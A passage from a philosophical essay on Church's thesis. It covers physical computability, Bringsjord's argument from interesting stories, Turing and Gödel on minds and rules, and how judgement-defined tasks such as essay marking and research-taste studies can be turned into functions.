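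The table argument from the previous section gives a weaker result without using Church's thesis or any physics beyond the assumption of finiteness. If a person can distinguish only finitely many situations in a lifetime, and has a fixed response to each, then a finite table contains all the responses. But the table leaves out the brain's intermediate steps.

Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, examines the best-known arguments from Church's thesis to the view that inner computations explain mental abilities, and finds them unsound. He treats that view as an empirical hypothesis. Even a successful simulation of those abilities would not establish it because, as Searle's example of the weather suggests, a computer can predict a storm although the storm isn't computing anything.

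### Is the physical world computable?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy combines physical claims that David Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram made in 1985 into what it calls the Deutsch-Wolfram thesis: a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified accuracy. The qualification about accuracy is necessary because a length in classical physics can be any real number, and most real numbers are uncomputable. Deutsch therefore argued that no Turing machine could simulate a classical system perfectly.

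Researchers have proposed several physical theses of different strengths, of which the Deutsch-Wolfram thesis is the middle one in this table.

| Claim | What it covers | A case that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | every function that a physical computing system computes is computable | a working relativistic computer |
| Bold (Deutsch-Wolfram) | a Turing machine can simulate any finite physical system to any accuracy | a natural process with an uncomputable course |
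| Total | a Turing machine can calculate every aspect of how a physical system behaves | a real material with an uncomputable property |

The total claim implies the bold one, which implies the modest one. A relativistic computer would refute the modest claim and therefore the other two, but an uncomputable property of a material might refute only the total claim.

In 1981, Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards found a possible counterexample to the bold claim. They showed that a wave obeying the standard wave equation in three dimensions can start from a computable condition and develop in an uncomputable way. Nobody knows whether a real wave could start like that. Hardly anyone would call a wave a computing system, so the example doesn't count against the modest claim.

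The total claim fails for the universal Turing machine, if we count an abstract machine with an endless tape as a physical system. Another machine can simulate it step by step, but no machine can calculate, for every input, whether it ever stops. Many questions in physics also concern an unlimited future, such as whether the solar system is stable.

In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf found an uncomputable property of idealised materials. The atoms in a material have a lowest possible total energy. The material is "gapped" if there is a definite step up to the next possible energy, and "gapless" if the possible energies continue upwards without a break. Whether there is a gap greatly affects how the material behaves. They described flat grids of atoms in which each atom interacts with its neighbours according to at most three finite tables of numbers. They encoded the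 halting problem in these tables, so that a method for telling which grids have a gap would also determine which programs stop. No Turing machine can do that, so none can tell from the tables whether each such material has a gap.

The result also matters for finite pieces of material, which can appear gapless at every size researchers try and become gapped at a much larger size. No program can compute the size at which this happens. So experiments on small samples, however many, are not always a reliable guide to large ones. This need not affect the Deutsch-Wolfram thesis, since a Turing machine may still be able to simulate each finite piece.

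Cubitt and colleagues admit that their materials are artificial, and they don't know whether the result extends to more natural ones. Copeland and Shagrir say there is "not a shred of evidence" that the total claim is false of the actual universe, but think it would be premature to call it true. They also consider the bold and modest claims unsettled. Physical randomness complicates the question, because a process that really did produce random digits forever would almost certainly produce an uncomputable sequence. But random digits don't help anyone compute anything in particular. Hodges points out that they contain no answers, unlike a list of the halting function's values, which would be an extremely useful oracle.

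### Recipes and other physical procedures

The philosopher Carol Cleland has argued since the 1990s that discussions of the thesis consider too narrow a range of procedures. A recipe for hollandaise sauce is a finite list of instructions that a cook can follow without ingenuity and that reliably produces sauce, but the cook is heating egg yolks and butter rather than manipulating symbols. The recipe works because of how egg yolks behave when heated, so on her view a procedure's effectiveness depends on causes in the world as well as on the form of its instructions. She concludes that Turing machines are a poor model for effective procedures in general, and that physical procedures might compute functions that no Turing machine can.

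The first part of this argument is right about recipes, but it doesn't threaten Church's thesis, which covers only methods that a person can carry out with pencil and paper. No Turing machine can make hollandaise, but making hollandaise is not calculating a function. To be a counterexample, a recipe would have to take numbers as input, perhaps as amounts of butter, and output the values of an uncomputable function. Even then it would count against Thesis M rather than Church's thesis, because it would rely on a physical process in the eggs that no person could carry out on paper. Smith similarly objects that Cleland moves without comment from functions that are effectively computable to functions that are computable by any means.

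Cleland could reply that pencil and paper also depend on causes, since the marks have to stay where the person puts them. That is true, but Church and Turing chose pencil and paper because Hilbert's decision problem was to find a method that a person could carry out.

The computer scientist Jon Doyle suggested a more definite example in 1982. A molecule left alone settles into a stable state, and its energy can take only certain separate values. Doyle observed that this settling can be "easily, reproducibly, and mindlessly accomplished", so we might count it as one basic step of a procedure. He suggested that adding this step to Turing's operations might allow us to compute functions that are not otherwise computable. Nobody has shown that a real molecule would make this possible. If one did, Copeland and Shagrir would call the procedure "neo-effective" and keep "effective" for the older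 idea.

Quantum computers provide a clearer example of a method that people can't carry out by hand. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in a combination of the states 0 and 1. Suppose a function f takes 0 or 1 and gives 0 or 1, and we want to know whether f(0) = f(1). A person has to work out both values, but a quantum computer can find out by applying f once to a combination of both inputs. *Not All Computational Methods Are Effective Methods* argues that two methods are different if the work they need grows at different rates, and that some quantum methods need less work than any known effective method. A person could simulate the quantum computer on paper, but would then be using a different and slower method.

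A Turing machine can compute any function that a quantum computer can. The state of n qubits is described by a list of 2ⁿ numbers, which a Turing machine can track to any accuracy. This can be very slow, because the list has about 10¹⁵ entries for 50 qubits and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. So quantum computers cast doubt only on claims about how fast functions can be computed.

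### The extended thesis

The extended thesis is a claim about the limits of machines. The computer scientist Andrew Yao stated it in 2003 for any device that people could build. In his version, if the device computes a function in T steps, a Turing machine can compute it in at most Tᵏ steps, where k is a fixed number that depends on the problem. With k = 2, for example, a task that takes the device a thousand steps would take a Turing machine at most a million. Quantum computing researchers usually state the thesis for Turing machines that can also toss coins.

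This makes the extended thesis an empirical hypothesis about physics. Yao pointed out that if it were true, engineers would only need to improve the technology behind existing designs to make computers more efficient. No fundamentally different kind of machine would be faster by more than a fixed power.

The best-known potential counterexample to the extended thesis is Peter Shor's method for finding the prime factors of a number. It runs in polynomial time on a quantum computer, and nobody knows a method that does so on an ordinary one. It refutes the extended thesis only if people can, at least in principle, build quantum computers that work on numbers of any length, and if no polynomial-time method exists for ordinary computers.

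The case that a quantum computer could be built to factorise large numbers has become stronger. In May 2025, Craig Gidney of Google estimated that a quantum computer with fewer than a million imperfect qubits could factorise a number with 2,048 binary digits in under a week. In 2019 he and Martin Ekerå had estimated that this would take 20 million. Nobody had built such a machine, and even a working one would not strictly refute the extended thesis. The thesis is about how running times grow as inputs get longer, and any finite list of running times is consistent with growth no faster than a fixed power of the input length.

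The second condition remains unproved. Proposed factors are easy to check by multiplying, so if P = NP, ordinary computers can factorise numbers in polynomial time. A proof that they can't would therefore also prove that P ≠ NP, which is an open problem. The main evidence for the condition is that people have looked for a fast method and failed to find one. This kind of evidence can mislead, as many researchers trusted the Exponential Time Hypothesis for much the same reason before it was refuted.

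## Do people judge by an effective method?

A person following an effective method needs no insight. Searle gives the example of long division, which he can do by consciously going through the steps of an algorithm. But people also judge many things, such as whether a story is good, whether a portrait looks like its sitter and whether an argument is convincing, without going through steps they could write down.

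The instruction "answer yes if the portrait looks like the sitter" is finite and easy to understand, but following it takes the ability that an effective method is supposed to replace. Someone could instead divide the distance between the eyes by the width of the face, in both the portrait and a photograph of the sitter, and answer yes if the results are close. This takes no insight, but it would accept portraits of many other people and reject a good caricature. Face-recognition programs do far better. A person could in principle do the programs' arithmetic on paper, but people don't judge portraits that way.

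A reader can check a proof in a formal system of logic by an effective method, comparing each line with the rules. Readers can't check an informal argument this way. In his 1939 paper on logic, Turing described mathematical reasoning as a combination of intuition, which makes spontaneous judgements without conscious reasoning, and ingenuity, which arranges statements and diagrams so that nobody can seriously doubt the intuitive steps. Once the rules of logic are fixed, he said, people can find a proof by searching through all of them, and so "ingenuity is replaced by patience". But people still need intuition to see that the rules are correct.

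Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, discusses a puzzle by the philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman. If a flat cut slices one corner off a solid with flat faces, what happens to the numbers of corners, edges and faces? Most people picture the cut. The old corner disappears and a new face appears, with one corner and one edge for each edge that met at the old corner. A cube therefore goes from 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces to 10, 15 and 7. Sloman thinks that digital computers can't replicate this kind of spatial reasoning. Rapaport replies that an ability is computable if a program can reach the same results, even by other means. A program can work out the new numbers in this puzzle by addition alone.

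A judgement can therefore be computable even if the person making it doesn't compute it. Rapaport (1998), in *How minds can be computational systems*, compares this with the planets, whose motion people can calculate from Kepler's laws although the planets arguably calculate nothing. If people judge by insight, Church's thesis doesn't apply to their judgements, but a Turing machine might still give the same verdicts. Refuting the thesis would require finding a judgement that people make by an effective method and that no Turing machine can match.

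### Interesting stories

Selmer Bringsjord thinks he has found a counterexample to Church's thesis in the set of all interesting stories. He first presented the argument at a philosophy meeting in 1993 and returned to it with Konstantine Arkoudas in *On the Provability, Veracity, and AI-Relevance of the Church–Turing Thesis* (2006). A story is a finite string of symbols, so we can code it as a number, and whether it is interesting becomes a yes/no question about that number.

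Bringsjord claims that this set is productive. A set is productive if some computable function, given the code of any machine that stops only on members of the set, returns a member on which that machine never stops.

The standard example of a productive set is the set of programs that run forever when given their own code. We have already seen that no machine stops on exactly these codes. By the same reasoning, a machine M that stops only on members of the set can't stop on its own code. M's code is therefore a member that M misses, so f can just return the code it receives. No machine stops on exactly the members of a productive set, so membership is not even semi-decidable.

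The argument has two premises:

1. The set of interesting stories is productive.
2. People can effectively decide which stories are interesting.

The first premise implies that no Turing machine can decide which stories are interesting, and the second implies that there is an effective method for deciding this. If both premises are true, Church's thesis is false. The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts the thesis has to reject at least one premise.

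Bringsjord supports the second premise by arguing that people judge stories quickly and all the time. Smith quotes him as calling it a "brute fact" that a normal, well-adjusted person can effectively decide whether a story is interesting, and adding "Try it yourself!" Most people who try will agree that a story in which a man buys milk and goes home is dull.

Smith replies that this shows only that people can decide, which is not the same as deciding effectively. Looking something up in Wikipedia is a way of deciding too, and so is consulting a cleverly tuned neural network, but "effective" requires a step-by-step procedure of a particular kind. Readers can't tell by introspection whether they are carrying out such a procedure when they find a story interesting. (Smith's neural network is a less clear example than Wikipedia, since a person could do its arithmetic on paper. That would be an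 effective method for getting the network's verdicts, but someone would still have to show that those verdicts were correct.)

He also asks whether people can decide in every case, because it may not be determinate which stories are interesting. If some stories are neither clearly interesting nor clearly dull, there are many sets of "interesting stories", which differ in how they sort the unclear cases. To threaten the thesis, Bringsjord would have to show that every set that gets the clear cases right is undecidable. If even one of them is decidable, a program can agree with people wherever they have a definite answer. (Whether one person's clear case is another's is a further problem.)

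### Is the set of interesting stories productive?

One reason to believe the first premise is that writers can get around any formula. Suppose a program accepts only stories that contain a betrayal and a surprise ending. A writer who knows this can write an interesting story with neither. If someone changes the program to accept that type of story too, the writer can think of another type.

This resembles what f does, but the writer relies on talent, while f has to be computable, and a computable f could be used to generate interesting stories. A machine that never stops on anything trivially stops only on interesting stories, so f produces an interesting story that it misses. Given a new machine that stops only on that story, f produces a second one. Repeating this, with each new machine stopping on exactly the stories found so far, gives a program that writes new interesting stories forever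 and never writes a dull one. Anyone who calls the set productive because they think no program could match the inventiveness of human writers is therefore committed to the existence of such a program.

Bringsjord could retreat to the weaker claim that the set is undecidable, which is all his argument needs. But then a story that one program, or a hundred, classifies wrongly is not enough. The writer has to be able to produce such a story for every possible program, including programs as complicated as the reader's own brain. We know that writers can do this for simple formulas they understand. The question at issue is whether they could do it for a program that responded to stories exactly as readers do.

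The fact that judging a story is much easier than writing one might also be used to argue that judging is uncomputable, but it is no evidence for that. If a program could decide which stories were interesting, another program could go through all texts in order and print those that passed. This may seem an absurd way to produce good fiction, but the only obstacle is the time it would take. With 26 letters and a space, there are more than 10⁷⁰⁰⁰ texts of 5,000 characters, and almost all of them are gibberish. An author can't search through them, so being able to judge stories doesn't make someone a writer, even if judging is computable.

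The two premises are also in tension over the length of stories. Only finitely many stories are short enough to read in a lifetime, so a finite table of verdicts would decide them all. A productive set is infinite, so the first premise must include stories of unlimited length, but Bringsjord's evidence for the second premise comes only from stories people can read. This would not matter for long division, because a division with a trillion digits repeats the same steps as a short one. But nobody knows what it would mean for a person to find a story interesting if reading it took a billion years and they forgot the beginning within the first century.

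Rapaport doubts arguments of this kind because nobody has described a mental ability exactly enough to prove mathematically that it is uncomputable in the way the halting function is. An exact definition of "interesting" might allow such a proof, but Bringsjord would then have to show that the definition agrees with readers' verdicts. That claim, much like Church's thesis, would link an informal notion to an exact one.

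### Bringsjord's answers

According to Anand, who quotes the 1993 paper, Bringsjord considers the assumption that all human thinking consists of effective processes, perhaps in the brain. If this assumption is true, Church's thesis implies that all thinking is computable. Bringsjord reasons that if thinking turns out not to be computable, and the evidence that it consists of effective processes still stands, then Church's thesis is false.

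This could help with Smith's first reply, because readers need not be aware of the processes in their own brains. But it changes the meaning of "effective", because a brain process may be one that no person could carry out by rule. Such a process might be a counterexample to the claim that Turing machines can simulate brains, but not to Church's thesis. If a person could carry the process out by rule, someone could in principle write the rules down, and others could check whether any step was beyond a Turing machine. Bringsjord has not supplied such rules for judging stories.

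Bringsjord also accepts the requirement he used against Kalmár, that a single method must work for every input. Readers may not meet this requirement. They may like one story for its plot, another for its jokes and a third because it breaks a convention they hadn't noticed before. Anand calls the objections to the argument from stories reasonable but inconclusive. That may be fair, since nobody has proved that readers don't follow a uniform method, but the burden is on Bringsjord to show that they do.

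His other answer, in *In Defense of the Unprovability of the Church-Turing Thesis*, written with Naveen Sundar G., is that the mind can "effortlessly hypercompute", meaning that it can compute what no Turing machine can. Smith mentions one supposed case, involving the picture proof that ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on get as close to 0 as we like. The picture might show a square cut in half, then one of the halves cut in half, and so on. Bringsjord and Arkoudas apparently hold that people who understand the proof have completed infinitely many steps in a finite time.

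Smith finds this hard to take seriously and reports that the philosopher Darren Abramson rejects it. A viewer can understand the picture by grasping that each cut halves what is left and drawing a conclusion about all the cuts. The same reasoning can be written as a proof of a few lines, which a machine can check. Someone who completed infinitely many steps, like the accelerating machine of the previous section, could also run a program for infinitely many steps and report whether it had stopped. Understanding the picture doesn't enable anyone to do that.

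### Hofstadter's versions of the thesis

Even if Bringsjord's argument leaves Church's thesis intact, it might refute a stronger claim about people. Douglas Hofstadter listed several such claims in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* and called them versions of the Church-Turing thesis. His "standard version" is that if a being sorts numbers into two classes by a method that always gives an answer in a finite time, and always gives the same answer for the same number, then some program gives exactly the same answers. The "public-processes version" adds the condition that the being can reliably communicate the method to another being through language.

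| Hofstadter's version | What it says about programs |
|---|---|
| Public-processes | A program can match any consistent sorting if one being can teach the method to another in language. |
| Standard | A program can match any consistent sorting by a being that follows a method. |
| Isomorphism | A program can match any such sorting, and at some level its steps correspond to the being's mental steps. |
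| AI | A program can simulate mental processes of any sort. |

The standard version doesn't require the being to know how it reaches its answers. Hofstadter discusses the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who found many correct formulas without being able to explain where they came from. If Ramanujan had been able to sort all numbers correctly without knowing how, the standard version would imply that a program could sort them too, but the public-processes version would not.

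Smith's reply to Bringsjord, that deciding is not the same as deciding by an effective method, does not defend the standard version. If readers always reached a verdict, never changed their minds and could handle stories of any length, and if the set of interesting stories were undecidable, then the standard version would be false whether or not the readers used an effective method. Its defenders therefore have to rely on the other objections, that "interesting" may have no definite boundary and that nobody has shown the set to be undecidable.

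They also need a positive reason to believe the claim. Turing's analysis of a person calculating doesn't supply one, because it is about people who follow explicit rules. Much depends on what counts as a "method". Suppose an immortal being tosses a coin the first time anyone mentions a number, writes the result in a notebook and looks it up whenever the number comes up again. This being always answers in a finite time and never contradicts itself, but with probability one no program gives the same answers for all numbers. Hofstadter presumably wouldn't count coin tossing as a method. But if a method must leave nothing to chance or insight, the standard version amounts to little more than Church's thesis.

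The consistency condition also excludes much ordinary judgement. People who loved a book at fifteen may find it dull at forty. The philosopher James Fetzer argued that a friendly smile or a familiar scent can prompt very different thoughts in what seem to be the same circumstances, and took this as evidence that such thinking is not computational. Rapaport replies that the circumstances may only seem the same. A person at forty has read more books, so the input to the judgement is the book together with everything the reader remembers. A program could also take those memories as input, but its task would no longer be to sort books.

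The public-processes version is closer to Church's thesis, but it covers more. An experienced editor might teach an assistant to choose stories by saying "look for a character who wants something badly". This is communication through language, and with practice the editor and assistant may agree reliably. But the instruction works only because the assistant already knows what wanting something badly is like, and an effective method can't depend on such knowledge. The evidence for the thesis therefore doesn't fully support the public-processes version.

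### Rules of conduct and laws of behaviour

Some people argue that because nobody can write down rules for what people do, people are not machines. Turing discussed this argument in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, his 1950 paper on whether machines can think, and called it the argument from informality of behaviour.

Turing agreed with its starting point. He thought it impossible to provide rules for every eventuality, even for traffic lights alone. A driver may have a rule to stop at red and go at green, but a faulty signal may show both at once. The driver may decide that stopping is safest, but that decision may cause another difficulty later.

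He took the underlying reasoning to be that if people had a definite set of rules by which they regulated their lives, they would be no better than machines, but there are no such rules, so people are not machines. This is a fallacy, like arguing that Rex isn't a dog because all poodles are dogs and Rex isn't a poodle. There could be machines that don't regulate themselves by rules of this kind.

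Turing suspected that the argument seems convincing because people confuse rules of conduct with laws of behaviour. Rules of conduct are precepts such as "stop if you see red lights", which a person can be aware of and act on. Laws of behaviour are laws of nature applied to the human body, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". Replacing the rules of conduct in the argument with laws of behaviour improves the reasoning, because Turing accepted that something is a machine of some sort exactly if such laws govern it. But the premise that people have no complete set of them becomes much harder to defend. We can see from cases like the faulty traffic light that people have no complete rules of conduct. Only scientific observation could find complete laws of behaviour, and no amount of searching would justify saying that there are none.

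Turing supported this with a small program he had set up on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage. Given one sixteen-figure number, it replied with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict its response to an untried number. The machine followed complete laws, which Turing had written as its program, but observers who saw only its inputs and outputs could easily have concluded that there were none.

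The distinction also applies to judging stories and portraits. An effective method consists of rules of conduct, so if readers have no such rules for recognising an interesting story, Church's thesis doesn't apply to their verdicts. Laws of behaviour might still determine the verdicts, and a machine might be able to calculate them. But Turing noted that something governed by such laws need not be a machine that moves between separate states, so the laws alone don't show that a Turing machine can simulate a reader.

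### Gödel on the developing mind

Gödel had a different objection to the idea that people think by rule. In a short note from 1972, headed "A philosophical error in Turing's work", he disputed Turing's assumption that a person calculating has only finitely many states of mind. He wrote that the mind "in its use, is not static, but constantly developing". He argued that people understand abstract terms more precisely as they use them, and keep coming to understand new ones. They have only finitely many such terms at any moment, but the number may grow without limit during a procedure.

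The logician Wilfrid Hodges (1998), in *Turing's philosophical error?*, reads Gödel as suggesting that people might compute some things by "mental procedures" that no "mechanical procedure" can compute. This suggestion does not contradict Church's thesis, which covers only effective methods, also called mechanical methods by logicians. Gödel had praised Turing for defining mechanical computability correctly, and continued to accept the definition. Smith describes Gödel's later note as a change of topic, and credits Shagrir with a careful defence of that reading. According to Cassou-Noguès (2008), Gödel could hold both views because he took Turing's thesis to be about procedures whose rules consider only the form of symbols and ignore their meaning, whereas Turing had set out to define finite procedures in general. A procedure that depends on understanding what the symbols mean might be finite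 without being mechanical in Gödel's sense.

Gödel's example was set theorists adopting stronger and stronger axioms about infinite sets. A simpler example starts with Peano arithmetic, which can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent. Someone who trusts it can add its consistency as a new axiom, then do the same for the resulting stronger system, and so on.

A machine can carry out these steps as well as a person can. After infinitely many stages, one can combine all the systems so far into a single system and begin again. In his 1939 paper, Turing gave intuition a role at this point. He proved that for every program that never stops, some way of describing the stages soon leads to a proof that it never stops. But some descriptions are defective, and no Turing machine can pick out all and only the sound ones. A person who could always recognise the sound ones could do what no machine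 can, but Turing gave no method for recognising them.

Gödel admitted that the process of finding new axioms was far from well enough understood to form a well-defined procedure. Turing's argument from the note of instructions applies to such a process because it doesn't assume a fixed number of states of mind. If someone could write down a systematic way of developing new concepts that a person could follow from a note without insight, then by that argument a machine could follow it too. If nobody can write it down in this way, it may be a real human ability, but it is not an effective method. To avoid both conclusions, Gödel would need a procedure that people can follow systematically but only by understanding it, and neither he nor anyone else has described one.

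In a conversation that the philosopher Hao Wang published in 1974, Gödel said that Turing's argument would apply to the whole mind if one also assumed that there is no mind separate from matter and that the brain works basically like a digital computer. Gödel rejected the first assumption as a prejudice of the time. Readers who accept both have no reason to expect people's judgements to go beyond what a machine can compute, but they are then relying on claims about minds and brains as well as on Church's thesis.

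### Lucas and Penrose

John Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that "minds are essentially different from machines", and Roger Penrose revived the argument in 1989. A machine that proves theorems works like a formal system. If the system is consistent and includes simple arithmetic, there is a sentence G that it can't prove, but Lucas says people can see that G is true. Raatikainen, in *Remarks on the Gödelian Anti-Mechanist Arguments*, finds the idea natural and attractive and says people keep putting it forward, but according to Rapaport most logicians think it is wrong. The standard reply is that people can see only that G is true *if* the system is consistent, and the system can prove that too. To assert G outright, they would have to know that the system is consistent. They may know this about Peano arithmetic, but a machine that matched everything a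 mathematician can prove might have rules so complicated that nobody could tell. Seeing that a simpler machine's G is true doesn't help, because a second machine can prove that sentence too. The mathematician might not even be consistent. Turing said in 1951 that a machine is reliable if it doesn't break down, whereas mathematicians make a certain proportion of mistakes. He thought these mistakes were unavoidable if mathematicians were sometimes to hit on an entirely new method.

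## What is the correct output when only human judgement defines it?

A proof is right or wrong whatever a mathematician thinks of it, so Turing could say that mathematicians make mistakes. Many tasks have no such independent standard. People judge what mark an essay deserves, which of two posters looks better and whether a joke is funny, and nobody has a separate test that could prove all the judges wrong. In these judgement-defined tasks, the correct output is whatever some person or group judges correct.

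Only functions are computable or uncomputable, and a function pairs each input with exactly one output. Suppose three examiners give the same essay 62, 70 and 71. Until somebody decides which number counts, "the mark the essay deserves" does not name a function, so neither Church's thesis nor the proofs that the halting function is uncomputable apply to it.

### From verdicts to a function

If three examiners give an essay 62, 70 and 71, the correct mark could be the mean (67⅔), the median (70) or the lowest (62), and each choice defines a different function. The examiner could also be part of the input, so that the same essay has a different correct output for each examiner. If a judge gives different answers at different times, the output can be a frequency, such as 0.7 for a joke that gets a laugh seven times in ten. Or the task can allow several correct outputs, as translation does, and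 then a program succeeds if it always gives one of them.

The choice of rating scale also affects how consistently people judge. In *Classification of speech nasality of individuals with cleft lip and palate*, students rated how nasal recorded voices sounded, and some recordings came up twice. The students repeated their own rating 53.75% of the time on a four-point scale and 72% on a three-point scale. Part of that difference is due to chance, since someone rating at random would repeat their rating 25% of the time on the four-point scale and 33% on the three-point scale.

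Rewards can also change the question that graders answer. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes graders with a master's degree or doctorate who scored essays for $15 and a chance of a $10 bonus. The experimenters told them that their chances would rise if their scores resembled those of other graders. This is a sensible way to discourage careless marking, but it also gives graders who want the bonus a reason to report the scores they expect others to give. If they all do this, the scores may not record anyone's own opinion of the essay.

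Somebody also has to choose the judges. For *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026), 80 raters scored 140 essays by language learners, and the researchers kept 12 of the raters after checking each one's consistency. The check compares a rater's scores with what a statistical model predicts from the rater's severity and the learner's ability. This is a reasonable way to exclude inattentive raters, but a rater who noticed something that all the others had missed would also fit the model badly. The paper also distinguishes between giving the same marks and ranking the essays in the same order. If one examiner always gives five marks fewer than another, their marks differ but their rankings match, so whether they agree depends on whether the task's output is a mark or a ranking.

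### One judge or a majority

The simplest choice is a single judge, asked once about each input. This always gives a function, though it may be hard to explain why that person's verdict should bind anyone else. A majority seems fairer, and for yes/no questions an odd number of judges always produces an answer. With more than two options, it may not. Suppose three judges rank the outputs A, B and C like this:

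| Judge | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Three judges compare outputs A, B and C. Judges 1 and 3 prefer A to B, judges 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and judges 2 and 3 prefer C to A. For each output, there is another that two of the three judges prefer, so no output is the majority's best. The majority's preferences are circular even though each judge's are consistent. The French mathematician Condorcet described this problem in 1785.

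A machine can compute the majority's verdict on each pair by counting, but "the output that the majority likes best" is undefined here. The halting function, by contrast, is defined for every program, although no machine can compute all its values.

We could force a result by comparing two outputs and then comparing the winner with the third. But A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, so the output held back until the end always wins, and the person who sets the order chooses the result. Giving two points for a first place and one for a second doesn't help either, since each output gets three points.

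Such cycles need not be common. If three judges rank three options at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or one in eighteen, contain a cycle, and judges who share some opinions should produce fewer. But in 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that a voting rule for three or more options can meet three conditions only if it always follows the preferences of one particular judge. The rule must turn any set of rankings into one ranking without cycles, it must put X above Y whenever every judge does, and its order of X and Y must depend only on how the judges rank those two. Points systems do not meet the last condition, so adding another option can reverse the order of the first two.

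Once someone fixes a rule, including a way to break ties, it defines a function that a machine can compute from the judges' rankings. In the example above, though, the judges' opinions are perfectly balanced, so the tie-break would decide the winner.

### How often judges agree

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested the assumption that experts would agree if asked carefully enough, using research proposals in AI safety, a field where it is often impossible to check a proposal against results. The aim was to see whether AI models could predict which of two proposals experienced researchers would prefer, which first required finding out whether the researchers agreed with each other.

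A language model wrote three proposals for each of 45 questions. Four researchers judged the proposals for each question, drawn from a group of ten with six months to four years of experience. They scored each proposal from 1 to 5, said how confident they were, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair.

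Before the discussions, the researchers agreed 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. Afterwards overall agreement was 49%, so talking to a partner did not by itself bring people closer to those outside the conversation. But agreement was 68% for preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after the discussion, and 83% when the researcher's two scores also differed by at least two points, though the 83% figure comes from only 18 pairs of proposals.

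To get more pairs, Baig and colleagues also compared proposals written for different questions. They kept the strong-confidence, two-point cases and let no proposal appear more than ten times, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers agree with the preferences in this set 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, the figure is 83%.

The judges spent 90 minutes scoring fifteen proposals for five questions and 60 minutes discussing them, an average of ten minutes per proposal. A commenter on the forum LessWrong thought the resources in *TASTE* were too limited for a considered opinion.

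The best AI model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of the pairs. The others scored within the range that guessing could produce, including Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, chance can move a score by about ten percentage points either way, so the ranking of the models means little. The gap between the models and the researchers is more informative.

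People also judge the same thing differently on different occasions. In *Inter- and Intra-Rater Reliability of a Standardized Infrared Thermographic Cellulite Severity Classification*, five readers with the same training graded a set of infrared scans twice. Their two grades matched in 325 of 390 cases (83.3%), and the rest differed by one step. One reader repeated only two-thirds of the grades, and another repeated 97.4%. This is a favourable case for consistency, because the task was narrow and the procedure was standard.

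*Nationwide validation of the CLEO tool* concerns a more open question, how relevant pharmacists' interventions are in German hospitals. The 79 raters judged clinical, economic and organisational relevance, and 61 of them repeated their judgements after 14 days. Agreement between raters was below 0.67 for all three kinds of relevance, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Raters' agreement with their own earlier judgements, measured on a different scale with the same maximum, was above 0.60 throughout and reached 0.74 for clinical relevance. The 31 raters with at least ten years' experience agreed with each other less than the whole group did, so limiting the panel to them would not have produced a more definite answer.

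We can't tell from these percentages why people disagree. Suppose there is a right answer for every pair of proposals, and each researcher independently finds it with probability p. Two researchers agree if both are right or both are wrong, which has probability p² + (1 − p)². This equals 77% when p is about 0.87. The task would then have a definite function that researchers calculate with occasional errors, and the majority of three researchers would be right about 95% of the time. But the figure would also be 77% if there were no right answers and the researchers' tastes coincided on that share of the pairs, in which case asking more people would only show which taste is more common.

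### An ideal judge

Recordings of the discussions in *TASTE* help to separate these possibilities. Baig and colleagues sorted the disagreements by cause.

| Cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| It was unclear how far the proposals answered the question | 5% |
| One researcher did not know about relevant earlier work | 9% |
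| They had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work elsewhere | 23% |
| They weighed importance, feasibility and novelty differently | 21% |
| Other reasons | 19% |

Misreading, confusing text and ignorance of earlier work account for 32% of the disagreements, which more care or better writing could remove. In principle, experiments could settle the disputes about facts. But there may be no fact that would settle the 21% that come from weighing importance, feasibility and novelty differently.

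One response is to define the correct output as what an ideal judge would say. In a 1757 essay, the philosopher David Hume defined the standard of taste as the joint verdict of critics with good sense, delicate feeling, practice and no prejudice. An ideal judge of research proposals would read carefully, know the literature and correctly predict how the experiments would turn out. Under this definition, ordinary judges can be wrong, which fits how people talk. Someone who dismisses a book and admires it ten years later usually says they had misjudged it.

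Defining the correct output as an ideal judge's verdict may not give a single function, because two ideal judges could weigh novelty against feasibility differently. We also can't ask an ideal judge for a verdict. And idealising can turn a computable task into an uncomputable one. If the ideal judge always answers and is never wrong about mathematics, the judge's verdicts on whether programs halt match the halting function, which is uncomputable. An actual logician would get some of these cases wrong and sometimes say "I don't know".

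Researchers who want a firmer standard than a panel's opinion have judged work by later events. *TastyBench* ranks papers by how quickly they collect citations. *IdeaTaste* (2026) has AI models write proposals from the literature up to 2025 and scores them by how closely they match what the same research communities published in 2026. In an experiment with six models, four research areas and more than 90,000 proposals, the models used the communities' tasks and methods but rarely their concrete approaches. This score would penalise a proposal better than anything the community tried, but that seems to have been rare, because experts who reviewed proposals without knowing their origin gave the lowest ratings to those that matched no human paper.

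Citations and publications still reflect human judgement, though from many more people. A program could predict citations well and still disagree with a panel of researchers, because "research taste" refers to a different function in each case.

### Past verdicts and new cases

Suppose one judge has given verdicts on a thousand stories. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) gives a reason to doubt that the judge was following a standard that fixes the right verdict on the next story. In his example, a teacher trains a pupil to write the series 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on. The pupil does well up to 1000, but then writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012, believing that this is going on in the same way. Every number up to 1000 fits the pupil's rule as well as the teacher's.

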